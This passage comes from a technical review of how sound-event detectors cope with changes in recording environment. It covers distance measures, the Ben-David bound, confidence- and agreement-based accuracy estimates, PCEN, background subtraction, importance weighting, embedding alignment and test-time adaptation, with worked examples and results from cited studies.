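| Entropy | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Complexity | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Acoustic complexity index | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Acoustic diversity index | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Bioacoustic index | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| AUC on unattended recordings | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The network did best in New York State, so a useful distance should be smallest there, but on three of the five indices it is largest there. Only the acoustic diversity index puts the regions in the right order. Any one index has a one in six chance of doing that by luck, and if the five were independent, at least one would do so about 60% of the time. The acoustic diversity index may still be worth testing on more sites, because it uses the spread of energy over frequency bands, as Latifi Bidarouni and Abeßer recommend.

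Perry and colleagues did not relate these distances to performance. They instead tested whether the index values of individual unattended clips predicted the cross-entropy loss of Perch, a network trained on aimed recordings. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.27, and few were significant. The number of species calling in the clip predicted the loss far better, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.91.

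To remove the effect of several species calling at once, they repeated the analysis using only clips with a single label. The five indices together then explained between 2% and 6% of the variation in loss in five regions, 19% in the High Sierra Nevada and 29% in Pennsylvania. These figures are rough because the data violated some assumptions of the regression. The direction of the relationship also varied by region. A higher acoustic diversity index went with a higher loss in Pennsylvania (a correlation of 0.40) and a lower one in the High Sierra Nevada (−0.23).

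Perry and colleagues suggest that Perch may handle the shift better than they had expected, but their measure of loss leaves room for doubt. It was exactly 0.693 for every clip without a labelled bird, so it could not reflect false alarms, which cause most of the damage in the one-band example.

### Equal distances with opposite effects

Imperfect data may explain some of these weak results, but a distance can fail to predict the loss even when the engineer knows both distributions exactly. Suppose the noise in the one-band example becomes 6 dB quieter instead of 6 dB louder. Noise-only clips now average 34 dB, and clips with an event average 49.7 dB. The noise is still 6 dB from the original 40 dB, so every distance between the old and new noise-only clips is the same as for the louder site. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is again 2, and a domain classifier is again right 84% of the time.

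With the threshold still at 45 dB, this move improves the detector, because the false-alarm rate falls from 4.8% to about 0.01% and the detection rate stays close to its old value, at 94%. The move to the louder site ruined the detector by raising the false-alarm rate to 63%.

With a single feature, the engineer could simply keep the sign of the change and treat quieter sites as safe. An embedding of 1,024 numbers has no such sign. There, the direction of the shift matters as well as its length. If the embedding z of a clip moves by Δz, the weighted sum in the last layer changes by

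w · Δz = ‖w‖ ‖Δz‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the shift and the weight vector w. A shift at right angles to w leaves the score alone, however long it is. For a shift in a random direction in an embedding of 64 numbers, the typical size of cos θ is 1/√64, or one eighth, so most of the distance has no effect on the score.

A distance based on features the detector doesn't use can be even more misleading. Suppose insects at the new site raise the level in an unused band by 30 dB. The detector's errors don't change, but if the standard deviation in that band is also 3 dB, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 30²/(2 · 3²) = 50, which is 25 times the value for the site with louder noise.

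Symmetric distances, such as the Fréchet distance and MMD, also have the same value in both directions between babble and wind, but only the change from babble to wind reduced accuracy in the language-identification experiment.

Distance also does not always show which detector will perform better. The improved drone detector of Vilhurin and colleagues had a much higher F1 score than the baseline, even though its embeddings separated the noise from the two microphones about as clearly as the baseline's did.

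### The Ben-David bound

A well-known theorem does connect distance to error. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved it in 2010, and Redko and colleagues give it in their survey. For every detector h in a family H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + ½d + 4√[(2V · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] + λ.

R_old and R_new are the error rates at the two sites. The distance d depends on how often two detectors from the family disagree:

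d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P_old(h ≠ h′) − P_new(h ≠ h′)|.

The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating d from only m unlabelled clips per site. V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of detectors is. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates at the old and new sites that any single detector in the family can achieve.

The proof, leaving out the sampling term, uses the detector h* that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong at the new site, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_new(h) is at most R_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than at the old site. The two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement at the old site is at most R_old(h) + R_old(h*). Since λ = R_old(h*) + R_new(h*), combining these bounds gives R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) +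 ½d + λ.

For the one-band example, let H contain every possible threshold on the level. Two such detectors disagree on the clips between their thresholds. With unlimited recordings, the square root vanishes and the other terms are easy to compute:

| | Noise 6 dB louder | Noise 6 dB quieter |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the old site | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Half the distance d | 34% | 34% |
| λ | 31% | 7% |
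| Upper limit on the new error | 70% | 46% |
| Actual new error | 33% | 3.0% |

The theorem holds in both cases, but neither limit is very useful. An error limit of 70% is higher than the error rate of random guessing, and a limit of 46% is hardly more useful for a detector that is wrong only 3% of the time. Nearly all the difference between the two limits comes from λ, which requires labels from the new site to compute. The part the engineer can measure without labels is the same in both cases.

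The bound is looser when recordings are limited. With 10,000 clips per site, δ = 5% and a single threshold, for which V is 1, the square-root term adds 19 percentage points. With V = 50 it exceeds 100%, and V is far higher for neural networks. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what a detector needs to work at a new site than for calculating its error rate. The detector must work at the old site, the sites must be similar as measured by detectors of its kind, and some detector of that kind must work at both.

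### Why a small distance is no guarantee

A small distance does not guarantee that a detector is safe to move, because the λ term can be large even when the distance is small. Suppose that no whales visit the new site, but half the clips there contain a pump exactly as loud as the whales were at the old site. The levels then have the same distribution at both sites, so every distance computed from them is zero. A detector with a 45 dB threshold still reports an event in 95% of the clips with the pump, and half of all its decisions are wrong.

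This is still a covariate shift for the full spectrogram if a pump's spectrogram never looks like a whale's. The detector fails because it receives only the level. No threshold on the level works well at both sites, so λ in the bound is about 50%.

Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that assuming covariate shift and a small distance d does not guarantee that learning succeeds, and neither does assuming covariate shift and a small λ, when the learner has only unlabelled data from the new domain. This is one of the impossibility results that Redko and colleagues list.

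These worst-case results show that no method can guarantee low error on those assumptions alone. They don't show how often real sites resemble the bad cases. But an engineer cannot check λ without labels from the new site, so a small measured distance isn't enough to conclude that error there will be low.

### Distance and confidence for single inputs

Some systems instead treat each input far from the training data as unreliable. Two recent studies of images suggest caution about this approach.

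Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined 13 networks that classify photographs of skin lesions. They were trained on labelled images from one collection and also trained to make a second collection indistinguishable from the first. Tran measured each image's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average, which scales deviations by how much the training images vary in each direction. Images from the second collection usually had smaller distances than images from the first, although their distances should have been larger if distance revealed unfamiliar images. The AUC for telling the collections apart by distance was about 0.40, when guessing would give 0.50.

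Classifiers trained on the embeddings to recognise the collection reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81, so the embeddings did contain the difference. But images from the second collection lay closer to the class averages, and more of them fell nearest to the most common class, so a low distance was a poor sign of familiarity. The study tested whether distance identifies the collection, which the networks' training had worked against, and did not test whether distance predicts errors. Low distances may also mislead in sound detectors trained to hide the recording site, like the best one in the study of babies' cries.

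*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared how well distance and confidence identify the mistakes of a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93% accuracy. Confidence, the highest probability the network gives to any class, had an AUC of 0.92, and distance from the average of the predicted class had an AUC of 0.82. Combining distance with two measures of confidence gave 0.88, which was worse than confidence alone. The study tested one network with a deliberately simple distance, on images from the same source as the training images, so distance may still do better when conditions change.

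### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Averaging the probability of the detector's chosen answer over all the unlabelled clips from a new site also gives an estimate of its accuracy there, since a detector that gives events a probability of 0.9 should be right about them nine times out of ten. If the probabilities are correct and the change is a covariate shift, the estimate approaches the true accuracy as the number of clips grows, however much the new inputs differ from the training data.

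Noise usually changes p(y|x), as the one-band example showed, and then the estimate can fail. Suppose the detector has learned the old site's probabilities perfectly and half of all clips contain an event:

| | Old site | Noise 6 dB louder | Noise 6 dB quieter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence of the noise | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy estimated from confidence | 95% | 91% | 97% |
| Actual accuracy | 95% | 67% | 97% |

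Unlike the distance, the detector's average confidence distinguishes the harmful change from the harmless one. As an estimate of accuracy, it is almost exactly right for the quieter site, but for the louder site it falls by only 4 points when accuracy falls by 28. The detector assigns high confidence to noise-only clips at 50 dB because, at the old site, clips at that level almost always contained an event.

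A common refinement chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of clips above it at the old site equals the detector's accuracy there, here 95%. The share of clips above the same threshold at the new site is the estimated accuracy there. This corrects for probabilities that were already too high or too low at the old site, but not for a change in p(y|x). For the louder site, the estimate is 90%.

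*A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* describes a network trained to recognise 24 classes of birds and frogs from Puerto Rico. Its median confidence was 0.82 on held-out recordings from Puerto Rico and 0.19 on recordings from Zimbabwe, where none of the 24 classes occurs. The drop is a clear warning, but even 0.19 is too high as an estimate of accuracy, since no answer could have been correct.

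At a zoo in Abu Dhabi, BirdNET reported tawny owls 466 times, with confidence as high as 0.999, although wild tawny owls are implausible there in July. The researchers suspect that the sounds came from captive animals or were not from birds. If they were not from birds, average confidence would have overestimated BirdNET's accuracy, because the false detections would have raised the average.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

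A different approach is to train two detectors and count how often they disagree on unlabelled clips from the new site. When they give different yes-or-no answers, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on a share D of the clips, their average error rate is therefore at least D/2. This bound holds for any change of environment, not only covariate shift.

The limit is useful only if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors in the one-band example both apply a threshold to the level, one at 44.5 dB and the other at 45.5 dB. At the louder site they disagree on only 7% of clips, which shows that their average error is at least 3.6%. Their average error is actually about 33%, because nearly all the loud noise that falsely sets off one detector also sets off the other.

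Suppose instead that the second detector uses a band that the new noise doesn't reach, so its error rate is still 4.8%, and that its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. The two then disagree on 34% of clips, so their average error must be at least 17%, close to the true 19%. Disagreement gives a much better estimate here, although it doesn't show which detector has failed. An engineer could get a better estimate by choosing detectors that use different frequencies or different training recordings than by training the same network twice.

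Researchers in image recognition have extended the idea to many networks at once. When the networks' accuracies in old and new conditions lie close to a straight line, as they did for the 40 speech-command networks, the agreement between pairs of networks often lies close to a line with a similar slope. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so the agreement line can be used in place of the accuracy line, which does. This pattern may not hold for a given change of noise, and checking it requires labels. The method also cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share. If all the detectors had learned to rely on the hum of one hydrophone, they would agree almost everywhere, and they would all fail at a site where the hum had a different cause.

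## Methods that reduce the loss

Engineers can try to adapt a detector to a new site without labelled recordings from that site. They can change the spectrogram, the training recordings, the training penalty, the embedding or the detector already in use. Each method depends on an assumption about how the sites differ. If the assumption is wrong, the method can make the detector worse, a result called negative transfer.

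### Per-channel energy normalisation

Per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which helped to detect migrating birds near Ithaca, divides the energy in each frequency band by a running average of that band's recent energy. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, introduced it to detect the command "Ok Google" from a distance. For energy E in band f at time t, the running average is

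M(t, f) = (1 − s) · M(t − 1, f) + s · E(t, f),

where the constant s sets how quickly M follows the sound. In the full formula, given earlier, α sets how strongly M reduces the energy, δ and r compress the result, and ε only prevents division by zero.

For birds outdoors, Lostanlen, Salamon and colleagues (2019), in *Per-Channel Energy Normalization*, use α = 0.8, δ = 10 and r = 0.25. With a negligible ε, and with E and M in multiples of the reference power, the result is

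(E / M^0.8 + 10)^0.25 − 10^0.25.

The table applies this to the average levels in the one-band example. It assumes that the noise is steady and that the call has just begun, so M still equals the noise power.

| | Old site, noise | Old site, call | New site, noise | New site, call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 40 dB | 50 dB | 46 dB | 51.1 dB |
| PCEN | 0.23 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

PCEN stabilises the background but cannot restore the lost SNR. The extra 6 dB of noise barely changes the value for noise alone, so false alarms stay rare. But the value for a call falls to 0.69, halfway between the old values for noise and for a call. A threshold set at that midpoint would miss about half the calls.

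PCEN can also cancel differences between microphones. If a new microphone records everything at a quarter of the power, both E and M shrink by a factor of four. With α = 1 and ε = 0, PCEN's output depends on E and M only through their ratio, so it stays the same. The same holds for any fixed frequency response that doesn't remove a band entirely.

Per-channel energy normalization (PCEN) relies on the wanted sound changing faster than the background. In an example recording from Lostanlen and colleagues, PCEN kept the bird calls and removed the sounds of insects and a passing vehicle. *Long-distance Detection of Bioacoustic Events* (2019) supports this with a proof that, at extreme settings, PCEN becomes a form of spectral flux, which measures how much the energy rises from one frame to the next.

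A steady target therefore raises M and lowers its own PCEN value. With the 60-millisecond average used for birds, M nearly reaches the level of a new sound after 0.3 seconds. If the 50 dB sound in the table continued, its value would fall from 1.15 to 0.34, barely above the 0.29 for noise alone at the new site. This could make hovering drones and ships' engines hard to detect. A longer average only delays the effect. However, the improved drone detector of Vilhurin and colleagues uses PCEN, so enough of a drone's sound can evidently remain for detection, perhaps because it fluctuates.

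There is good evidence that PCEN helps detect speech commands. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the share of missed commands by about 14 percentage points in recordings from a moving car, at one false alarm every ten hours, compared with a log-mel detector trained on speech at many loudness levels. PCEN also did better on clean speech recorded close to the microphone. *EdgeSpot* (2026) reports that adding PCEN alone improved keyword detection on a second dataset. PCEN's constants usually stay fixed after training, but *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* (2025) proposes a small network that adjusts them as conditions change.

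### Background subtraction on two bird collections

Background subtraction estimates the noise in each frequency band and removes it from the spectrogram. Frean and Marsland (2026), in *Mitigating Domain Shift in Bird Call Recognition*, compared it with PCEN and other ways of preparing spectrograms. They used two collections of New Zealand bird recordings, one from the Department of Conservation (DOC), which records across the country, and one from six sites in the Waitākere ranges near Auckland. Each collection had about 700 clips of ten species, grouped into nine classes. They matched the collections so that each species was about equally common in both, which largely rules out label shift as an explanation for the loss.

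They retrained an existing bird network on one collection and tested it on both, repeating each experiment five times. An answer counted as correct only if it named every species in the clip and no others. The best method took the logarithm of the spectrogram and then replaced each value with the median of five neighbouring frames, which removes brief spikes. It estimated the background in each band from the quietest 10% of frames and subtracted it. These are the accuracies:

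| Preparation | Waitākere to Waitākere | DOC to Waitākere | DOC to DOC | Waitākere to DOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 35.1% | 21.7% | 57.8% | 30.7% |
| Logarithm, median | 11.8% | 28.2% | 43.0% | 7.0% |
| Logarithm, subtraction | 17.1% | 23.4% | 42.5% | 20.3% |
| Logarithm, median, subtraction | 37.5% | 30.6% | 54.9% | 37.2% |
| PCEN | 29.1% | 20.3% | 56.5% | 32.5% |
| Box-Cox | 34.6% | 18.9% | 57.2% | 34.2% |

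(Box-Cox replaces the logarithm with a power function fitted to the data.)

Together, the median filter and subtraction raised accuracy on the unfamiliar collection from 21.7% to 30.6% in one direction and from 30.7% to 37.2% in the other. Neither step worked reliably alone. PCEN did slightly better than the plain logarithm in one direction and slightly worse in the other. Most of these accuracies varied by two to five points between runs, so the small differences mean little.

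Frean and Marsland also report the loss as a percentage of the accuracy that the same preparation reaches when the network trains on the target collection:

reduction = (in-domain accuracy on the target − cross-domain accuracy) / in-domain accuracy on the target.

This is the reference-model comparison that Gonzalez and colleagues used for speech enhancement, except that here the reference changes with the preparation. From DOC to Waitākere, the reduction is smaller for PCEN (30%) than for the logarithm (38%), but only because PCEN lowered the reference from 35.1% to 29.1%. PCEN's accuracy on Waitākere is lower, at 20.3% against 21.7%. The median filter alone has a reduction of −138% because its in-domain accuracy is only 11.8%. Frean and Marsland warn about such negative values, but PCEN's figure is easier to misread because it looks normal. Dividing by the same reference for every method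 avoids the problem. With the best in-domain result in the table, 37.5%, as the reference, the loss is 42% for the logarithm, 46% for PCEN and 18% for the median filter with subtraction.

PCEN sometimes scored higher across domains than within them, at 32.5% against 29.1%, but these numbers come from different test sets. On the DOC test set, the network trained on DOC recordings reached 56.5%, so the loss there was still large.

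Some of the DOC figures may be too high, because clips from one recording session could appear in both the training and test sets. This may exaggerate the loss from Waitākere to DOC. The Waitākere split kept each recording entirely in one set.

Even with the best preparation, the network trained on Waitākere correctly judged whether a DOC clip contained a tomtit only 69% of the time. Tomtits occur in about 9% of clips, so a program that never reported one would be right about 91% of the time. Missed tomtits can account for at most 9 of the 31 percentage points of error, so most of the errors were false alarms.

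### Added noise and more recording sources

Another option is to leave the spectrogram unchanged and mix noise into the training recordings, which gives the network examples of calls in conditions that the original recordings lack. This works best when the added noise resembles the noise at the new site. After such training, Baranger and Maison's speech-command networks made far fewer errors in noise but more errors on a different collection of speech.

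Frean and Marsland found little benefit from mixing their bird clips with sounds from Freesound, an online library. At a mixing ratio of 0.2, which corresponds to an SNR of roughly 12 dB, accuracy on the unfamiliar collection stayed about the same. At ratios of 0.6 and above, where the noise was stronger than the birds, accuracy fell. Using 1,000 different noise recordings instead of one made no clear difference. Frean and Marsland suggest that real background noise from the target sites might work better.

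Recordings from more places also vary in microphone, distance and animal behaviour, which artificial noise does not reproduce. Napoli and White (2023), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for the Cross-Dataset Detection of Humpback Whale Calls*, tested how many sources a detector needs. They collected about 100 minutes of underwater sound from 13 sources and grouped it into nine domains, each containing both humpback whale calls and other sounds. They trained a small network with 7,154 weights on one to eight of the domains and tested it on the rest. They applied PCEN to all the spectrograms.

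In the whale collection, performance on unfamiliar domains improved with more training domains and levelled off at about six, although most methods did worse with five than with four. Adding domains also added clips, so the test does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. The speech-enhancement experiment by Gonzalez and colleagues is better evidence that variety itself helps, because it kept the amount of audio fixed. A detector for another sound may need more or fewer than six domains.

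When trained on eight domains, the small network outperformed a published humpback detector with 25.6 million weights, trained on 187,000 hours of sound from a single monitoring programme. The comparison was not entirely fair to the larger detector. Napoli and White chose difficult sounds for their collection and trained their own network on similar examples from the other domains. They also gave the larger detector one threshold for all sites, although its developers had used a different one for each site.

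### Importance weighting

If the training set already contains the conditions found at the new site, but in the wrong proportions, an engineer can give the rare ones more influence. Let S be the old site, T the new one, and ℓ(x, y) the penalty for the detector's answer to a clip. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same at both sites, so the average penalty at the new site is

E_T[ℓ] = ∫ p_T(x) · Σ p(y|x) · ℓ(x, y) dx, with the sum over y.

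Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) gives

E_T[ℓ] = ∫ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · Σ p(y|x) · ℓ(x, y) dx = E_S[w(x) · ℓ], with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

Training on old clips with weights w(x) minimises an estimate of the penalty at the new site, without any labels from there. The weights can come from a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of clips from both sites, in which case w(x) is the classifier's probability that clip x came from the new site divided by its probability that x came from the old one.

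Recall the example in which the noise is at 46 dB on one night in ten at the old site and on every other night at the new one. Each clip from a loud night gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clip from a quiet night gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. This makes up for the different mix of nights, but it has a cost in precision. A common estimate of how many unweighted clips the weighted ones are worth is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

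For 10,000 clips with these weights, n_eff is about 3,600. If one night in a thousand had been loud at the old site, each loud clip would have a weight of 500. The ten loud clips would then account for half of the training penalty, and n_eff would fall to about 40.

Weights grow rapidly as the feature distributions at the two sites move apart. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, n_eff is roughly n · exp(−Δ²/σ²). For the noise-only clips in the one-band example, Δ is 6 dB and σ is 3 dB, so 10,000 clips give an n_eff of about 180. With ten independent features that each shift by one standard deviation, n_eff falls below one. An embedding can have more than a thousand features, and a domain classifier can often identify the site from them almost perfectly, which makes nearly all the weights either huge or close to zero.

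Weighting the old site's clips can't correct for loud nights if the old site never had one. The old clips then represent only the quiet half of the new site's clips, and the weighted average leaves out every error the detector makes on the loud half.

Weighting also fails when p(y|x) changes, as it does in the one-band example when the level is the only input. The best threshold at the old site is 45 dB because most clips above that level contain an event. Giving more weight to all clips at 47 dB doesn't change the proportion that contain an event, which is nine in ten. The best threshold therefore stays at 45 dB whatever the weights, although the best threshold for the new site is 48.6 dB.

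A simpler kind of reweighting samples equally from each recording condition. Gong and colleagues tested it on 271,380 mosquito recordings, 97.9% of which came from one condition. With equal sampling across the whole collection, one clip from the smallest condition would count as much as about 1,300 from the largest. The task was to recognise nine species, each in conditions absent from that species' training data.

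The effect of equal sampling depended on the pre-trained network that supplied the embeddings. It lowered balanced accuracy by 7.1 points with Perch 2.0, the best of them, and raised it by 3.4 points with the last layer of HuBERT, the worst. Embeddings from an earlier and better layer of HuBERT lost 5.1 points, so the difference between networks for animal sounds and for speech does not explain this. Equal sampling brought seven of the eight embeddings that Gong and colleagues tried to between 17.5% and 19.5%, lowering the good ones and raising the worst. One plausible reason is that the network was trained repeatedly on the same few rare recordings and learned their peculiarities.

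### Aligning the embeddings

Correlation alignment (CORAL) makes embeddings from two sites more alike by comparing their covariance matrices. In its simplest form, training minimises

average cross-entropy on labelled clips + λ · Σ (C_S(i, j) − C_T(i, j))², summed over all pairs of features i and j,

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the embeddings and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term doesn't need labels, so the target clips can be unlabelled.

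Adversarial training instead trains the network to make a domain classifier fail. In each training step, the layers that produce the embedding move against the gradient of

L_label − λ · L_domain,

where L_label is the penalty for wrong labels and L_domain is the classifier's penalty for naming the wrong site.

Alignment works in a version of the one-band example where half of the clips at each site contain an event. The mean level is 45 dB at the old site and 48.6 dB at the new one. Alignment shifts and stretches the levels at the new site until their mean and standard deviation match those at the old site. The old threshold of 45 dB then corresponds to 48.6 dB at the new site, which is the best threshold there.

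Now suppose the noise doesn't change but only 1% of clips at the new site contain an event. Alignment moves the threshold to the new mean, 40.1 dB, which raises the false-alarm rate from 4.8% to 49%. The detector would have worked well without alignment. Aligning overall distributions works only if the class proportions are similar at both sites, and the calls of a rare whale rarely meet that condition.

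Alignment can also erase information that helps identify the species, if that information is in features that differ between sites. *Learning Domain-Robust Bioacoustic Representations for Mosquito Species Classification* (2025) gives this explanation for why an adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one.

Frean and Marsland found almost no gain from adversarial training. With the plain logarithm, accuracy on the unfamiliar collection fell from 30.7% to 30.1% in one direction and from 21.7% to 21.2% in the other. With background subtraction, it rose from 37.2% to 37.5% in the first direction and fell from 30.6% to 30.3% in the second. They suggest that subtraction had already removed most of the difference between the collections, but this doesn't explain the lack of a gain with the plain logarithm. The small number of clips is another possible cause.

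Napoli and White used the humpback recordings to compare eight adaptation methods with ordinary training. For each method, they adjusted the trained network's embeddings using unlabelled target clips, then trained a new last layer. With eight training domains, the best method was only 0.2 percentage points better than ordinary training on average, well within the uncertainty. Every method did worse than ordinary training in at least one domain, and some made the detector useless. Napoli and White also tried several adversarial methods but left them out of the comparison because they did not work.

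Adaptation was more useful when training data were scarce. With a single training domain, a method called scatter component analysis improved balanced accuracy by 14 percentage points. The benefit shrank as the number of domains grew and was no longer significant at about six. Adaptation therefore seems most worthwhile when recordings come from only one or two places. Napoli and White found no pattern for predicting which method would work in which domain.

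The poor results may be partly because networks train on small batches of clips, which give noisy estimates of how much the data distributions differ between sites. In *Improving Distribution Alignment with Diversity-Based Sampling*, Napoli and White (2024) measured this error using 43,385 clips from Madagascar, the UK, Hawaii and Australia. With 32 random clips per location, estimates of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of that difference, were off by 33% on average. To reduce the error, they chose varied clips for each batch using either k-means++, which picks a random clip and then favours clips far from those already chosen, or a determinantal point process, which gives low probability to batches of similar clips.

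They trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, using unlabelled clips from the fourth for alignment:

| How they chose the batches | Ordinary training | CORAL | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.3% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| Determinantal point process | 91.6% | 94.0% | 85.2% |
| k-means++ | 92.9% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

With varied batches, CORAL did better than ordinary training, but by only 0.9 points when both used k-means++. Adversarial training stayed well behind. The best version of CORAL reached just 91.5% when it aligned only the three training locations with each other, without clips from the fourth. These results are somewhat optimistic because Napoli and White chose settings such as the strength of the penalty using labelled clips from the test location, which an engineer with no labels from the new site couldn't do.

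The mosquito recordings provide the clearest case for alignment. A published network reached a balanced accuracy of 88.1% in familiar conditions but 17.5% in unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 11%. Gong and colleagues kept Perch 2.0 fixed and trained only a small classifier on its embeddings. With ordinary cross-entropy and slightly altered embeddings, the classifier reached 23.2%. Adding a penalty for the maximum mean discrepancy between the training conditions raised this to 29.6%. An objective with six terms reached 30.5%, and removing CORAL from it made no significant difference. The single penalty helps substantially, but the classifier is still wrong most of the time. One trained version assigned 47% of the recordings of *Anopheles*, the genus that carries malaria, to another genus.

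These results don't show that alignment generally works or generally fails. Derrida and colleagues also found little difference between alignment and ordinary training for language identification. Ordinary training on several sources is the sensible baseline for any new method, and many published gains probably look larger because they were measured against a weaker one.

### Adapting the detector while it runs

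Test-time adaptation changes a trained detector using the unlabelled clips that it receives in use. Because the original training data are no longer necessary, it suits someone who has downloaded a finished detector. A widely used method, TENT, makes the detector's answers more confident. For a detector with one score y, it adjusts some of the weights to reduce the entropy

H = −y · ln y − (1 − y) · ln(1 − y),

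which is zero when y is 0 or 1 and highest when y is 0.5.

Adapting the detector by minimizing the entropy of its outputs can help if clips with and without an event form separate groups. Few clips then lie between the groups, so a threshold placed there leaves few uncertain answers. At the louder site in the one-band example, however, the groups overlap so much that their combined distribution has a single peak at 48.6 dB, which is also the best threshold. Entropy is highest with the threshold at that peak and falls as the threshold moves away in either direction. If adaptation can change only the threshold, it lowers it from 45 dB, away from the best value, and the false-alarm rate rises from 63% until the detector reports an event in every clip.

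*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes the same process in networks for medical images. When conditions change, groups of embeddings merge, the network assigns the merged group to one class, and minimising entropy increases its confidence in the mistake. The paper's remedy balances how much each predicted class contributes to the adjustments. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) instead uses only clips with low-entropy predictions. Both methods may miss confident mistakes, such as classifying noise as a call because it closely resembles one.

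These methods have had more success in speech recognition. Liu and colleagues adapted a recogniser to each utterance separately and then restored its original weights, so errors could not build up from one utterance to the next. With air-conditioner noise, this cut the word error rate from 28.1% to 17.5% at an SNR of 10 dB, and from 65.0% to 40.6% at 0 dB. Contrary to what *Adapt in the Wild* recommends, they gave more influence to uncertain frames, because many of these contained speech and discarding them would lose words. An utterance also contains many different speech sounds, which makes the recogniser less likely to collapse to a single answer.

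The same method, TENT, lowered error rates in some tests of single-word classifiers and raised them in others. Shao and colleagues tested it with the sound of someone doing the dishes at an SNR of 10 dB. On one collection of spoken digits, the error rate fell from 67.9% to 17.2%. On a collection of 30 spoken words, it rose from 33.1% to 77.3%, but on a different random split of that collection, it fell from 26.7% to 18.3%. The type of noise made little difference, so a user could not have used it to decide whether to adapt.

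A more elaborate method, CoNMix, reduced errors in all these cases, for example from 11.5% to 8.5% on the 30 words. But it used the entire test set before making any predictions. The original version had also made some results worse, so Shao and colleagues had to change its training objective for each collection. Noticing that results have become worse requires labels.

Bird detectors are especially prone to collapse. *In search of a generalizable method for source-free domain adaptation* (Triantafillou and Boudiaf, 2023) reports tests of six methods on a network trained on aimed recordings. None consistently improved the network's results across six collections from unattended recorders, and several often made them worse. Unlike a spoken digit, which must be one of ten, a bird recording may contain no species at all, so TENT can reach low entropy by giving every species a probability near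 zero.

The NOTELA method improved results consistently. It makes the network's predictions for clips with similar embeddings more alike, then trains the network to reproduce those predictions while randomly switching off some of its internal values. This assumes that clips with similar embeddings usually contain the same species. If a loud insect dominates the embeddings, the method could spread mistakes instead of correcting them.

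The order of the clips can also determine whether adaptation helps. Many methods recompute the mean and standard deviation of each internal feature from the latest batch. This also aligns distributions, so it works poorly when the batch has an unusual mix of classes. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this on ship recordings in batches of 16 five-second clips. When they shuffled the clips, three adaptation methods identified the type of ship with about 72% accuracy, compared with 68.8% without adaptation. In the original order, a batch often contained only one ship, and accuracy fell to about 42%. Shuffling test clips can therefore make a harmful method look useful.

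Hu and colleagues' alternative keeps the embedding networks fixed. It corrects the input spectrum for slow changes, combines predictions from consecutive clips and adjusts the threshold for rejecting unknown sounds. A separate classifier continues to learn but has only a small share of the vote. In one test, giving it half the vote lowered the overall score from 54.0 to 50.8 because the classifier drifted towards whichever ship was passing.

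Their overall score combines the share of known ships that the system accepts and classifies correctly with the share of unknown sounds that it rejects. The full system scored 57.2, compared with 28.9 for a single network without adaptation. About half of that gain came from using more networks, including three large pre-trained ones, which raised the score to 42.7 before any adaptation. On vibration recordings of machine bearings, the unchanged system scored 65.7, while a network without adaptation scored 74.7. The system did better only after they changed the limit on its threshold for that dataset.

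A method for audio-language models avoids learning from its own answers altogether. These models classify a recording by comparing its embedding z with the embedding C of a text such as "the sound of a dog". In *Drift-Augmented Scoring*, Vo, Zaheer and Park (2026) also embed descriptions of the same sound in noise and compute the average direction δ from the plain description to the noisy ones. The score for each class is then

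z · C + 0.25 · (z · δ) = z · (C + 0.25 · δ).

This method shifts the text embedding of each class once, before any recordings arrive, so it cannot drift, but it also cannot adapt to the noise at a particular site. It raised accuracy on a collection of city sounds from 64.8% to 69.7%, averaged over signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB. Several other corrections lowered accuracy, some by more than 14 points even at 0 dB.

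The correction gives a useful gain in accuracy, but the gain was nearly the same in loud and faint noise. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.0% at an SNR of 20 dB, and from 54.8% to 59.2% at 0 dB. It therefore fell by about 18 points between 20 and 0 dB, with or without the correction.

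## What can be claimed about a detector in a new environment

An engineer who has adapted a detector to a new site still doesn't know how often it will be wrong there. Usually the only available error rate comes from a test at the old site. The argument against quoting that figure for the new site has three premises:

1. An error rate measured on a sample of clips is an estimate for the distribution that the clips came from.
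2. The new environment has a different distribution.
3. Unlabelled recordings from the new environment cannot show whether p(y|x) has changed.

An engineer can't claim that a detector's error rate at one site holds at another without labels from the new site or an assumption about how the two sites differ.

This conclusion doesn't mean that the detector will do worse at the new site. In the one-band example, the error rate fell from 4.8% to 3.0% when the noise became 6 dB quieter. But the engineer can't tell from the old test whether the error rate will also fall at the new site.

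### Have large pre-trained models closed the gap?

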